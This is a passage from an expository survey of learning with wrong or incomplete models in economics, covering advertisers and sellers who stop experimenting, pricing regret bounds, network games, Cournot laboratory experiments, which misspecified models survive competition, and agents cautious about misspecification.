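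*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives a related condition for algorithms that always choose the action that currently looks best. They succeed only if the long-run results of any inferior action are enough to show that it is inferior, and in that case any reasonable algorithm would succeed too. The advertiser's problem doesn't meet this condition, because average sales of 90 at an action of 8 are exactly what the firm would see if 8 were the best action.

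### Overconfidence by accident

Heidhues and colleagues assume that the manager in their model is overconfident and can never revise that belief. Kaji and colleagues derive similar learners without assuming this. They call a learner overconfident if it overestimates the intercept, which is what it achieves without the action, and underconfident if it underestimates the intercept. The firm with estimates of 26 and 8 is overconfident, and attributes sales that came from advertising to its baseline.

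In a simulation of 2,000 advertisers, the true values were 10 and 10. The advertisers had the same payoffs, the same correct model and the same initial belief, and differed only in the noise. The initial belief was centred loosely on the truth, with a standard deviation of about 3 for the slope. After 5,000 periods the estimates had practically stopped moving and lay very close to the curve of self-sustaining pairs, with 56% of the advertisers overconfident and 44% underconfident.

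A dogmatic firm can reach the same resting point by a different route. Suppose a firm is certain that its intercept is 26 and starts with the correct slope. It plays 10, sells 110 and concludes that the slope is (110 − 26)/10 = 8.4. It then plays 8.4, sells 94 and revises the slope to 8.10. It eventually settles at 8, where an outside observer cannot distinguish it from the open-minded firm.

If someone made both firms vary their spending widely for long enough, though, the open-minded firm would learn the true intercept and slope. The dogmatic firm would still assume an intercept of 26 and fit the best slope it could around that.

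Kaji and colleagues also prove that an open-minded learner can stay near the wrong belief (26, 8). If the learner starts close enough to this belief and sure enough of it, the probability of staying nearby can be as close to one as desired. The result only covers learners who start out both wrong and confident, but it shows that overconfidence can last even when it isn't absolute.

### Why foresight does not guarantee learning

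All of these advertisers ignore the value of information. A firm that planned ahead would sometimes spend more or less than looks best today in order to learn something it could use later. Even that may not solve the problem.

Kiefer and Nyarko (1989), in *Optimal Control of an Unknown Linear Process with Learning*, had already studied learners who take the value of information into account, and proved that their beliefs and actions converge. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, show that the limit is generally wrong. Their learner discounts the future, so that a payoff one period away counts for δ times as much as a payoff now, with δ below 1. For every such δ and every optimal plan, the slope estimate converges to a wrong value with probability one at almost every regular pair of true values. (In Part II, "regular" means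 roughly that one action is clearly best and that the average outcome matters to the payoff there.)

A rough calculation for the advertiser, which ignores any later learning, shows what goes wrong. Moving the action by d away from the one that looks best costs d²/2 today. If the firm's recent actions were all alike, it also raises P by about d². Not knowing the slope costs the firm 1/(2P) per period on average, so the experiment reduces that cost by about d²/(2P²) in each later period. Counting all later periods, the benefit is

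δ/(1 − δ) × d²/(2P²)

The cost and benefit of an experiment both grow with d², so a small experiment has no better ratio of benefit to cost than a large one. Experimenting is worthwhile only while P² is below δ/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.99, the firm should stop when P, the precision of its belief about the slope, reaches about 10, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32. With δ at 0.9999, it should continue until P is about 100, so a more patient firm learns more but still stops eventually.

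The full proof is harder because the earlier theorem requires a smooth rule, and an optimal plan may jump from one action to another. Kaji and colleagues show that, once beliefs are precise, the optimal action stays extremely close to a smooth rule under which the agent fails to learn, and the difference is too small to change the result.

It follows that a plan with any chance of learning regular values completely is not optimal for any δ below 1. This is consistent with the fact that many algorithms like Thompson sampling learn the best action in suitable problems, since researchers usually judge those algorithms by whether the average loss per period goes to zero. By that standard, a loss in the first million periods doesn't matter, because infinitely many periods follow. Kaji and colleagues show that this amounts to infinite patience, and that an infinitely patient learner can learn everything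 without lowering its average payoff.

Their simulations give some sense of how easily a forward-looking firm gets stuck. In one case the true intercept and slope were both 1, and the firm initially estimated the slope at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This prior wasn't dogmatic, since the truth was only one standard deviation away, yet after 1,000 periods the median estimate was 0.53. When the firm started at 1.5 with the same uncertainty, the median was 1.36. However, these firms were very impatient, with a δ of 0.6, and by the calculation above they had little reason to experiment. I expect a firm with a δ of 0.99 would make much smaller errors.

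This model also leaves out that real firms often have to set prices in fixed steps, and that changing prices can cost them money. Kaji and colleagues show that in either case an optimal learner eventually stops changing its action, and its slope estimate is wrong with probability one. With fixed steps, this result requires that ties for the best action have probability zero.

### Rules that do learn

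Transversality fails for a learner that only wants to hit a target. Suppose a firm wants average sales of 90 and chooses a = (90 − k̂)/b̂. It plays 8 whether its estimates (k̂, b̂) are (26, 8) or (18, 9). The firm's action stays the same when its estimates change in ways it can't detect from its data.

That helps it learn. Its action responds instead to errors in its estimate of the average outcome. These errors are typically about 1/√t after t periods, and the sum of their squares grows without limit.

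Kaji and colleagues work out a case with a target of 0 and actions between −1 and 1. If the initial belief is centred on an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, with a variance of 0.001 for each, the learner finds the truth with probability at least 96.8%. They also show that if those central values are true, the learner can't settle near the false belief that the slope is 2 while its precision stays finite.

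This learner has the least to gain from learning the true parameters. An action of 8 does produce average sales of 90, so a firm that aims for 90 and believes (26, 8) is already choosing the right action. By contrast, a central bank that wants inflation on target but also dislikes moving its instrument will compromise between the two, and its rule then satisfies transversality unless inflation would be on target without intervention.

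The other way to learn is to keep the variation from dying out. In the example with two demand lines, the seller only has to stay at least a fixed distance from the uninformative price of 1. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller who does this becomes sure of the true line exponentially fast. They also modify the short-sighted rule in two ways, each of which keeps the total expected loss, compared with a seller who knew the line from the start, below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

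An advertiser who has to learn both an intercept and a slope must keep varying its action, because avoiding any single action is not enough. If it switched forever between 0.1 above and 0.1 below the action that looked best, it would add about 0.01 to P and lose 0.005 in every period. It would eventually learn the truth, but no firm that discounts the future would find it worthwhile to do this forever.

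## What an agent must vary or observe to recover the truth

The platform user who plays 1.6 believes that x̂ = 0.6 and ŷ = 0.68. Unlike the advertiser, this user can find the truth with a single trial.

### One different action

Suppose the user plays 1.0 for one round. Their beliefs imply a payoff of 1 − 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.68 = 1.78, but they receive 1.90. Subtracting the known part, α_i a_i − a_i²/2, from each payoff leaves a_i x + y:

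1.6x + y = 1.64
1.0x + y = 1.40

The difference is 0.6x = 0.24, so x = 0.4 and y = 1. The trial earns 0.06 less than the 1.96 the usual action would have earned. From then on the user plays 1.4 and earns 0.02 more per round, which recovers the loss in three rounds.

Any other action would have worked too. Trying 1.5 would even have earned 1.975, more than usual, but the user couldn't have known beforehand which direction would raise the payoff. Doing nothing for a round would have shown y directly but lowered the payoff by 0.96.

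### Neighbours who react

The calculation assumes that x and y are the same in both rounds. In the learning process that Battigalli and colleagues study, agents respond to the payoff of the previous round, so nobody reacts to a trial until the round after it. Suppose ten other agents each play 1, with weights on the user that add up to 0.4 and a γ of 0.1, and each responds to the user's last action with a weight of 0.04. One round after the user drops to 1.0, each of the others drops to 0.976. That lowers x to 0.390 and y to 0.976, and the user's conclusion now depends on which rounds they compare:

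| Rounds compared | Inferred x | Action the user then chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Last round at 1.6 and first round at 1.0 | 0.400 | 1.400 |
| Last round at 1.6 and second round at 1.0 | 0.456 | 1.456 |
| First round at 1.0 and an immediate return to 1.6 | 0.334 | 1.334 |

Only the first comparison gives the true value. In the second, the user blames their own inactivity for a loss that partly comes from the others' response. Collecting more payoffs alone doesn't solve this, because x and y take new values in every round in which the others react.

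The second figure is still useful for a user who wants to change their activity permanently, because the others' reaction is a real consequence of the change. If the user counts that first reaction, their best permanent action is about 1.46.

### Noise

If the payoff also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, one round at each action estimates x with a standard error of 0.24. This is larger than the user's mistake of 0.2, so the user has to repeat the trial.

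Suppose the user plays either d above or d below 1.6 in each round. After n rounds, the standard error is 0.1/(d√n), and the user has lost n × d²/2 in payoff compared with staying at 1.6. A larger d reaches a given standard error in fewer rounds, but the total loss is the same. For a standard error of 0.05, the loss is 2 whether the user takes about 44 rounds with d = 0.3 or 400 rounds with d = 0.1. At a gain of 0.02 per round, the user needs about 100 rounds to recover that loss.

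A longer experiment gives the neighbours time to react, so the order of the trials matters. If the user alternates between 1.6 and 1.0, the neighbours are always responding to the action the user has just switched away from, and the estimate of x approaches the wrong value of 0.334. Tossing a coin before each round makes the user's action unrelated to the previous one, so the delayed reactions become part of the noise.

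### Other people's trials

Others may be experimenting at the same time. Suppose the ten others all happen to play 0.9 in the round when the user tries 1.0. Then x is 0.36 and y is 0.9, and the user receives 1.76, very close to the 1.78 they predicted from their false belief. The user would infer that x is 0.63 and become more confident in a belief that is further from the truth.

If the others' changes are independent of the user's, the error they cause averages out with repetition. But if everyone tends to experiment at the same time, more data only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value. In the market that Light and Wang study, correlated price experiments bias each seller's estimates, yet the mean squared distance between prices and their eventual level still shrinks at a rate of about 1/√T over T periods. That matches the best known rate for related markets that converge to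 Nash, so fast convergence doesn't show that the sellers have measured their own effects correctly. Light and Wang also argue that methods other than fitting straight lines can pick up the same bias when they learn from the same price changes.

Independent timing is hard to guarantee. A shock to the whole market may prompt many pricing systems to start exploring again at once. Watching competitors' prices removes the bias if the seller can see all the prices that matter, but a seller on Amazon may also compete with other websites and local shops. Light and Wang mention an algorithm by Yang and colleagues in which firms experiment on a prescribed schedule and reach the Nash equilibrium, but competitors would have to agree on the schedule.

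### What lasting experiments cost

Researchers who study pricing measure regret, the total payoff a seller can expect to lose over T periods by not knowing demand from the start. They mostly consider a seller without rivals who has to learn an intercept and a slope, as the advertiser and the platform user do.

Let J be the sum of squared differences between the seller's past prices and their average. Ignoring constants, the squared error in the seller's estimate of the best price is about 1/J, so charging the estimated price costs about 1/J per period. But once the average price is near the best one, any price far from the average is also far from the best, so the price variation that produces J costs the seller about J in total. If J grows like t^g after t periods, then over T periods the experiments cost about T^g and the remaining errors cost about T^(1−g). The sum grows most slowly when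 g is one half, with both parts about √T.

Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, prove that no pricing rule can guarantee regret (revenue lost by not charging the best price) that grows more slowly than √T over T periods. They also prove that a rule comes within a logarithmic factor of this rate if it meets two conditions at every period t. First, J, the sum of squared deviations of past prices from their average, must be at least some multiple of √t. Second, the squared gaps between the prices charged and the prices that looked best at the time must add up to no more than some multiple of √t. A seller who never tests other prices can violate the first condition, and one who tests in a constant share of periods violates the second. In both cases regret can grow in proportion to T, which means the seller keeps losing a fixed amount per period on average.

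Rules in between do better, but how well they do depends on how much they test. In one set of simulations by Keskin and Zeevi, regret grew roughly like T^0.64 when the rule forced J to grow like t^(1/4), and like T^0.70 when it forced J to grow like t^(3/4).

*Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, by den Boer and Zwart (2014), gives a design that meets the conditions. The seller charges the price that looks best, unless it lies in a slowly shrinking "taboo interval" around the average of past prices. In that case, the seller charges the price that looks best outside the interval. They prove that regret grows no faster than T^(1/2+δ) for any δ > 0, and no faster than √T log T if demand is linear with normal noise.

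For the platform user, such a rule might require an action at least t^(−1/4) away from the past average, which is 0.5 in round 16 and 0.1 in round 10,000. Once the user's estimates are good, following the rule lowers their total payoff by at most about 100 over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million. Moving 0.1 up or down in every round would lower it by only 50 over 10,000 rounds but by 5,000 over a million, so the shrinking distance is better only for someone who will stay on the platform for a long time. Kaji and colleagues showed that an agent that discounts the future won't find it worthwhile to learn everything.

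Keskin and Zeevi describe a simpler design, in which the seller charges each of two fixed test prices about √t times in the first t periods. For example, it charges each about 100 times in the first 10,000 periods and 1,000 times in the first million. The design's regret also grows no faster than √T log T, but the seller has to keep returning to prices it knows are poor, whereas with the taboo interval the price converges to the best one.

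A seller loses far less revenue while learning if it already knows average demand at one price. Keskin and Zeevi give the example of banks that have offered the same interest rate on loans for years. If that rate isn't the best one, each loan offered at a better rate lets the bank compare demand with demand at the old rate, so it learns the slope of demand without moving away from the rate it prefers. The lowest achievable regret over T periods then grows like log T rather than √T. Between 10,000 and a million periods, log T grows by only half, while √T grows tenfold.

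Some of the platform's users are in the bank's position. Someone who read the site for a long time before posting knows y, the value of reading alone. Every active round after that gives them information about x, so they don't need to vary their activity. This works only as long as y stays the same.

A seller with several products must also choose the direction of its price changes. If it always raises and lowers two prices together, it learns only their joint effect. In Keskin and Zeevi's solution, which they call orthogonal pricing, the seller makes successive price changes at right angles to each other. With two products, it could raise both prices, then raise one and lower the other.

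### Which variation recovers which unknown

A seller controls all its own prices, but an agent in a network controls only one of the actions that determine its payoff. By varying that action while the others stay fixed, the agent can separate x from y but cannot learn any individual weight.

As in the rank condition, the agent can learn the weights only if it sees the others' actions vary separately. With a global term in the payoff, it must also vary its own action. If γ is 0.1, the user plays 1.6, and a neighbour with a weight of 0.04 goes on holiday, the neighbour's action drops from 1 to 0 and the user's payoff falls by 1.6 × 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.164. The user would see the same loss if the neighbour had no link to them and γ were 0.164. If the same neighbour is away while the user plays 1.0, the loss is 0.14. The loss differs by 0.024 when the user's action changes by 0.6, so the weight is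 0.024 / 0.6 = 0.04 and γ is 0.14 − 0.04 = 0.1.

| What varies | What the agent sees | What it can recover | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Its payoff | a_i x_i + y_i | x_i and y_i separately |
| Its own action | Its payoff | x_i and y_i | Individual weights and actions |
| Each of the others' actions, separately | Its payoff and each action | a_i z_ij + γ for each agent j | z_ij and γ separately |
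| Its own action and each of the others' | Its payoff and each action | Every z_ij, and γ | Links among the others |

### Learning the network from neighbours' behaviour

An agent can learn about the links among other agents from its neighbours' behaviour, because they respond to their own links. Its own payoff doesn't show those links directly. In *Games Under Network Uncertainty* (Chaudhuri, Sarangi and Tzavellas, 2023), agents know only who their own neighbours are, and they use this to update a shared initial belief about the whole network. They play once, and may do more or less than they would if they knew the network. In *Learning Networks* (Chaudhuri, Park and colleagues, 2025), agents play repeatedly and watch their neighbours. After each round, an agent rules out every network in which a neighbour would have acted differently.

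In one example, three agents each have an α of 0.1, and links have weight 0.2. Everyone knows that agents 1 and 2 are linked and that agents 1 and 3 aren't. Agents 2 and 3 know whether they are linked to each other, but agent 1 thinks there is a 50% chance that they are. In the first round, agent 1 plays 0.1277, and agent 2 plays 0.1516 if the link exists and 0.1255 if it doesn't. Agent 1 sees which of the two agent 2 played and so learns the whole network. From the second round on, everyone plays the Nash equilibrium of the true network.

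In general, agents learn about their neighbours in the first round and about their neighbours' neighbours in the next. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that this learning ends by round d + 1, where d is the largest number of steps between two agents in any possible network. From then on everyone plays as if they knew the network.

Agents may still not know the network they are in. Suppose six agents all know that everyone has exactly two neighbours. They all play 0.1/(1 − 0.4) = 0.1667 from the start, whether they form one ring or two separate triangles, so an agent can watch its two neighbours forever without finding out whether they are linked to each other. An agent can identify the network if, among the networks consistent with what it knows about its own neighbours, each implies a different Nash action for the agent itself, or each implies a different Nash action for one particular neighbour.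 In the linear-quadratic game, an agent's Nash action differs between two networks for almost any strength of the links, unless the agent has the same number of routes of every length in both.

The theory assumes that agents share a correct view of how likely each network is, know the strength of the links, and work out what every agent would do in every possible network. With ten agents there are about 35 trillion possible networks. Villagers often can't guess whether two households know each other, so they are unlikely to reason like this.

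### Feedback in the laboratory

People who can see what others do may also copy whoever is doing well. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1999), groups of four players acted as firms that choose how much to produce, and the price fell as their total output rose. Each of the five treatments had six groups, and each group played 40 rounds. Total output would be 79.2 in the Nash equilibrium, 49.5 in a cartel, and 99 under perfect competition, where the price just covers the cost of production.

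| What players knew about the market | What they saw of the others | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and costs | Total output | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs | Each firm's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 93.6 |
| That conditions were constant and the same for all | Each firm's output and profit | 96.4 |
| Nothing | Each firm's output and profit | 138.9 |

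(The fourth row leaves out one group in which a player flooded the market.)

Players who saw only a total came closest to the Nash equilibrium, but they also knew how that total affected their profit. Players in the third row saw only their own profit and couldn't work out a best reply. Battigalli and colleagues' agents also see only their payoffs, but they know the payoff formula, which the experiment suggests is very important.

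Huck and colleagues also simulated firms that know nothing about the market and keep changing output in the same direction as long as profit rises. These firms ended up producing about 14.4 each, not far above the cartel level of 12.4. When several firms happen to cut output at once, the price rises and each firm attributes the rise to its own cut. The firms' experiments again interfere with one another, though the real players in the third row produced more than the Nash amount.

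*Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2000) isolates the effect of more detailed feedback in a follow-up experiment with 96 players. Every player knew the demand and costs. Half of the groups saw only the average action of the other three firms, while the other half also saw each firm's action and profit. Some groups chose quantities and others chose prices, with six groups in each of the four treatments.

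In the groups that chose quantities, average output per firm over the last 20 rounds was 74.7 with aggregate feedback, almost exactly the Nash level of 74.5. With individual feedback it was 83.4, and it rose to 86.1 in the last five rounds. Each of the six groups with individual feedback produced more than any group with aggregate feedback. If all four firms produced 83.4, each would earn 28% less than in the Nash equilibrium.

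Imitation can explain this. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces the most earns the most. If the others copy it, total output rises and everyone's profit falls, but the largest producer still earns the most. Huck and colleagues calculate that if firms always copied the most profitable one, apart from rare mistakes, they would end up producing 89.4 each.

The groups that chose prices behaved differently. The Nash price was 39.25, and the average price was 45.2 with aggregate feedback and 41.3 with individual feedback, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Huck and colleagues knew of no theory that would explain why the level of detail in the feedback mattered in one kind of market but not in the other.

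Forty rounds may also be too few to show where play ends up. When experimenters extended a similar quantity game to 1,200 rounds, output began to drop after about 100, fell below the Nash level, and came close to the cartel level in groups of two.

All the firms in these two experiments by Huck and colleagues had the same costs and the same position in the market, so a player who copied another was copying someone in the same situation. In a network, the most successful agent may earn more only because it is better connected. In the line of three, the middle agent earns the most. If the end agents copied its last action while it kept playing its best reply, all three would end up playing 0.1667, as they would if all three were linked. The middle agent's payoff would rise from 0.0116 to 0.0139, and each end agent's would fall from 0.0085 to 0.0083.

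## Whether a wrong model is noticed and abandoned

The platform user could correct a false belief with one trial because the true values of x and y were among those the user already considered possible. An agent whose model excludes the truth has a harder task, because it must notice that all its hypotheses are wrong and then find a better set. Whether it can notice depends on how well its model fits the data that arrive once behaviour has settled.

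### Errors that a test can expose

The learner who is certain that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time should expect about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 15, but will see about 500. Anyone who compares the forecast with the count will reject the 60% hypothesis, and more tosses will strengthen the evidence against it.

The same comparison would not help the firm that settled at a price of 5. That firm underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price, but it sells the 5 units it expects. If it is also right about the noise, its model gives the correct distribution of sales at that price, so no test on those sales can reveal the error. Experimenting with a price of 4 can make the error detectable with a simple test, because the firm would sell 7 units on average while its model predicts 6.

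The agent also has to test the right feature of the data. In an earlier example, the aggregate was 0.2 half of the time and 0.4 the other half, and one agent always expected 0.3. Its forecasts are right on average, but if there is little noise, a chart of its observations would show two clusters and almost nothing at 0.3. Esponda and Pouzo note that Arrow and Green's 1973 framework already required the whole distribution of outcomes, not just its mean, to match what people anticipate.

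A Bayesian learner never runs such a test, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the learner's list with one another. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the record is over 700 million times more probable under a fair coin than under the 60% hypothesis, but the learner never calculates this ratio because the fair coin isn't on the list. The learner compares 60% with alternatives such as 30%, which fit even worse, and becomes more confident in 60%. If every hypothesis on the list fit the record equally badly, the learner's beliefs wouldn't change at all.

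Esponda and Pouzo say that assuming agents consider only a fixed list of models suits people who don't recognise their bias, but that many people know their models are approximations. Some recent theories therefore allow agents to look beyond the list. For example, in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) asks which wrong models persist when people also consider alternatives.

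### Which wrong models survive competition

Even if nobody tests their own model, better models might spread because the people who use them earn more. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study this in a large population where each generation inherits a model but not the beliefs that go with it. People fit their model to the previous generation's data and choose the action that then looks best. Models whose users earn more become more common. The paper asks whether the population's behaviour eventually returns to what it was after a few people adopt a wider model, which keeps all the old hypotheses and adds new ones.

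A wider model need not change anything unless it fits the existing data better. Self-confirming equilibria therefore survive every widening, including one that adds the truth, because the old explanation already fits perfectly. The firm at a price of 5 is safe from competition in this sense. (Fudenberg and Lanzani count an equilibrium as surviving if at least one possible course of events leads back to it.)

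An equilibrium that misfits its data is more vulnerable, but a better fit doesn't guarantee a better action. Fudenberg and Lanzani replace the monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 with a population of sellers. Under the sellers' best-fitting hypothesis, the two prices look equally good, although the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. There are many equilibria, in which between 1/36 and 1/8 of the sellers charge the high price.

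Suppose a few sellers allow for slightly larger intercepts and slopes. What they conclude depends on where most of the data come from:

- If almost everyone charges 2, the main surprise is that sales at that price are 34 and not the 33.3 that this hypothesis predicts. The sellers with the wider model raise their estimate of the intercept. This makes a price of 10 look better, so they earn 20, and the wider model dies out.
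- If more than about 3% of sellers charge 10, the main surprise is that sales at that price are 2 and not 6.7. The sellers with the wider model raise their estimate of the slope, charge 2 and earn 68, and the wider model spreads.

The mistakes that survive are therefore cheap ones. They cost the average seller at most about 1.4 out of 68.

A larger change of model can overcorrect. In another of their examples, a worker faces a tax rate that jumps at a certain income but believes the rate is the same at every income. The worker works too hard and earns an income close to the jump. A worker who allows for a rising rate fits those data better, but assumes the rate rises as steeply everywhere as it does near the jump. This worker then works so little that they do worse than those who believe the rate is flat.

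Even an error that a test would easily detect can last. Suppose a buyer, like the one who bid for cars, thinks that the quality of what they get doesn't depend on their bid. The seller values the object at 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, and the buyer values it at 3.1 more than the seller does. The seller asks for exactly what the object is worth to them, and the buyer sees the asking price. A bid of 3 would earn 2.27 on average, but the buyer expects it to earn only 1.85, so they keep bidding 2, which earns 1.90.

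Their records contradict the assumption, since the objects with higher asking prices are always better. But a buyer who drops the assumption still has no data on objects with an asking price of 3, so they may see no reason to bid more. The outcome changes if buyers' tastes vary from one occasion to the next, raising or lowering the object's value to them by 1. The buyers then bid 3 when they especially like an object, so their records include some of the best ones. Anyone who allows for a link between price and quality learns to bid 3 every time, and their model spreads. Fudenberg and Lanzani infer that closed groups of similar people are more likely to keep wrong models, because their members act alike and so generate little variation.

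If a model makes two wrong assumptions, dropping only one may also be useless. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest this as one reason Ptolemaic astronomy lasted for over a thousand years. It held that the Sun goes round the Earth and that everything else goes round both, and giving up only one of these claims did not improve its predictions.

A new model can help others even when it harms those who adopt it. Doctors who noticed a similarity between morning sickness and insomnia prescribed the sleeping drug thalidomide to pregnant women, with terrible consequences for their babies. The tragedy also revealed that the drug stops blood vessels from growing, and doctors later used it successfully against myeloma, a cancer, which didn't depend on the theory about morning sickness.

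### When a wrong model earns more than the right one

In all these examples, other people's actions affect what an agent learns but not its payoff. When they also affect its payoff, a wrong model can succeed in another way. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) illustrates this with two firms that choose outputs a_1 and a_2. The price exceeds the cost of each unit by 1 − a_1 − a_2 on average. Firms that know this each produce 1/3 and earn 1/9, or about 0.111.

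Now suppose that a few firms are certain that each extra unit lowers the price by only half as much as it really does, and estimate the intercept from the prices they see. Such a firm produces 1/2, and a rival that has the correct model and recognises the mistaken firm does best to produce 1/4. The margin is then 1/4, and the mistaken firm earns 0.125. The mistaken firm believes that the margin is 5/8 minus half of total output. Since total output is 3/4, this formula correctly predicts a margin of 1/4, so no test on the firm's settled data would reveal the error.

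The mistake is profitable because it commits the firm to a high output. With its rival producing 1/4, the mistaken firm could earn 0.141 by cutting its output to 3/8. But if it were disposed to make such cuts, its rival would have produced more than 1/4.

The advantage lasts as mistaken firms become more common, although everyone's profits fall:

| Share of mistaken firms | Average profit of a correct firm | Average profit of a mistaken firm |
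|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| Half | 0.089 | 0.100 |
| Almost all | 0.071 | 0.080 |

If profits determine which model spreads, the wrong one takes over, and every firm then earns less than firms with the correct model did at the start. The error is hardest to detect when nearly all firms use the same model, whether right or wrong, because a mistaken firm then nearly always meets the same kind of rival and predicts the price exactly. In an even mix, it uses one estimate for both kinds of rival, so its price forecasts are off by about 0.02 with each.

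The result depends on firms recognising what kind of rival they face. If they couldn't, correct and mistaken firms would face the same outputs from their rivals, and a correct firm, which always plays a true best reply, could not earn less than a mistaken one. He and Libgober also prove that a wrong model never drives out the correct one when nobody's payoff depends on anyone else's action. The newcomers' model must also exclude the truth, because if it only adds false possibilities to the true ones, they can learn the truth and behave like everyone else.

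One model that leaves out the opponent does as well as any other against opponents whose models are correct. Its users believe that the outcome depends only on their own action, and they expect each action to earn what it would if the opponent gave a best reply. He and Libgober call this an illusion of control. The sellers who leave rivals out of their demand estimates make a similar omission, but they estimate the effect of their price from past data, which doesn't necessarily give them a useful commitment.

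A wrong model sometimes succeeds only because people can learn within it. In one example, people face one of two equally likely games for long periods. Those with the correct model earn 0.35 on average. No single fixed belief guarantees more than 0.325, because a commitment that helps in one game hurts in the other. People who consider two false hypotheses, one suited to each game, earn 0.40, because their data lead them to adopt the one that suits the game they are in.

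Learning can also make a wrong model do badly when few people hold it and well when many do. Suppose two partners each invest 1 or 2, and the return is the sum of their investments. Each partner earns their own investment times the return, minus 5.5 if they invest 2. Each earns 2 if both invest 1 and 2.5 if both invest 2, but investing 1 earns more whatever the other partner does. People with the correct model therefore always invest 1. People with the wrong model believe that the return is some multiple of the sum, minus 6, and they estimate the multiple.

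When these others are rare, they mostly meet partners who invest 1. They invest 2, see a return of 3 and estimate a multiple of 3, so they expect to earn 0.5 by investing 2 and nothing by investing 1. They do earn 0.5, while people with the correct model earn 2. When they are common, they mostly meet each other, invest 2, see a return of 4 and estimate a multiple of 2.5. With that estimate they still invest 2 with each other, which earns them 2.5, but only 1 with a partner who invests 1. People with the correct model, who can no longer exploit them, earn 2. The wrong model therefore does not spread when it is rare, but it persists once it is common.

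A perfect fit protects an equilibrium against the newcomers in Fudenberg and Lanzani's theory, but not against those in He and Libgober's, where firms with the correct model fit their data perfectly and still lose ground. Fudenberg and Lanzani's newcomers add hypotheses and make decisions alone, using data that others produced before they arrived. He and Libgober's newcomers can exclude the truth, and they change how their opponents behave.

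Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024) compare people's payoffs under different biases but don't ask which biases would spread. According to He and Libgober, the paper makes this comparison by giving each wrong way of reading signals a "learning efficiency index". Fudenberg and Lanzani note that the learner's actions don't affect the data in this work. This setup makes it possible to say which of two biases does more harm, but it leaves out the traps that agents create through their own data and the benefits of commitment.

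### Agents that distrust their own models

People who know that their models are simplifications might hedge against being wrong. Formenti adopts a distinction between three kinds of uncertainty: risk, where people know the odds but not the outcome; ambiguity, where they don't know which of their models is right; and misspecification, where they fear that none of them is.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci derived a way of choosing under this last fear from axioms about preferences. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, uses a version in which the agent gives each action this score:

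score = average over models q of the minimum over p of [expected payoff under p + KL(p, q)/λ]

For each model q on the list, the agent imagines an adversary who replaces q with another distribution p to make the action look bad, subject to a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q. The number λ measures the agent's concern that q is wrong. When λ is close to zero, the score is close to the expected payoff under q, and when λ is very large, it approaches the worst possible payoff. If q implies a normally distributed payoff, the score is the mean minus λ/2 times the variance, so the agent behaves as if it disliked risk.

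Lanzani's contribution is to make λ depend on experience. The agent compares the best hypothesis on its list with the best one from a much wider set, and sets

λ = log(probability of the data under the best wider hypothesis / probability under the best listed hypothesis) / (c × number of observations)

where c is a positive constant that is higher for a more tolerant agent. This builds the missing test of fit into the agent's decisions.

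For the learner who is certain of 60%, λ approaches 0.0204/c. Suppose this learner can take a bet on each toss that wins 1 for heads and loses 1 for tails, with a fee of 0.1. A learner who trusts its model values the bet at 0.1 and accepts it forever, losing 0.1 per toss on average. With c at 0.05, λ approaches 0.41 and the learner scores the bet at about −0.10, so it declines even though it still believes in 60%.

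This kind of caution does not protect the firm at a price of 5. Its model fits perfectly, so λ falls to zero and the firm keeps its price. The caution protects only against errors that a test on the agent's own data could detect.

Lanzani proves that dividing by the number of observations has two benefits when c is chosen suitably. The agent's long-run average payoff is never much lower than what it could guarantee in the worst case, and if its model is nearly correct, it does little worse than a Bayesian in an ordinary self-confirming equilibrium. In some problems, an agent that is always much more lenient or much more demanding than this loses one of these benefits.

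If the agent settles on an action whose results its model can't fully explain, the kind of equilibrium it reaches depends on how much of the misfit it blames on chance. A lenient agent blames nearly all of it on chance and ends up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. A demanding agent expects even short records to match its model closely and eventually acts as if the worst will happen. An agent that follows Lanzani's rule remains moderately cautious, and is more cautious the worse its model fits.

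Caution can improve or worsen the choice, depending on the mistake. A worker who thinks a progressive tax is flat works too much. A worker who also doubts this model works less, because the uncertain tax rate applies to a larger income when they earn more. A buyer who ignores the link between price and quality already bids too little, and caution can make them bid even less, since only staying out of the market carries no uncertainty.

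Caution can also prevent behaviour from settling. In Lanzani's model of monetary policy, a central bank understands the average effects of an aggressive policy but overlooks that it makes inflation more variable. While policy is conservative, the bank's model works well, so the bank worries less that the model is wrong and turns aggressive. Inflation then varies more than the bank's model predicts, so the bank worries more and returns to a conservative policy.

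Formenti finds a similar lack of regularity in self-confirming equilibria. Greater aversion to uncertainty has no consistent effect in general on the set of equilibrium actions, whereas better feedback can only shrink it. The effect of aversion is consistent if players observe their own payoffs and a further condition holds on how they penalise departures from their models. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each player chooses at random between actions that are equally good on average. A cautious player may refuse to play its part in one, because the actions may no longer look equally good to someone who doubts the model.

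### Evidence from people and AI systems

Taxpayer data provide some evidence that people don't fully trust their own models. Lanzani cites a study by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky in which about 40% of people had beliefs that matched a flat-tax rule of thumb, but 20% fewer acted on it. Doubt about the model would explain this gap. The same data would also fit a population in which everyone believes the rule but responds to it only partly, and Lanzani points out that caution would lead to this partial response too. Neither pattern shows that people hold back because they doubt the model.

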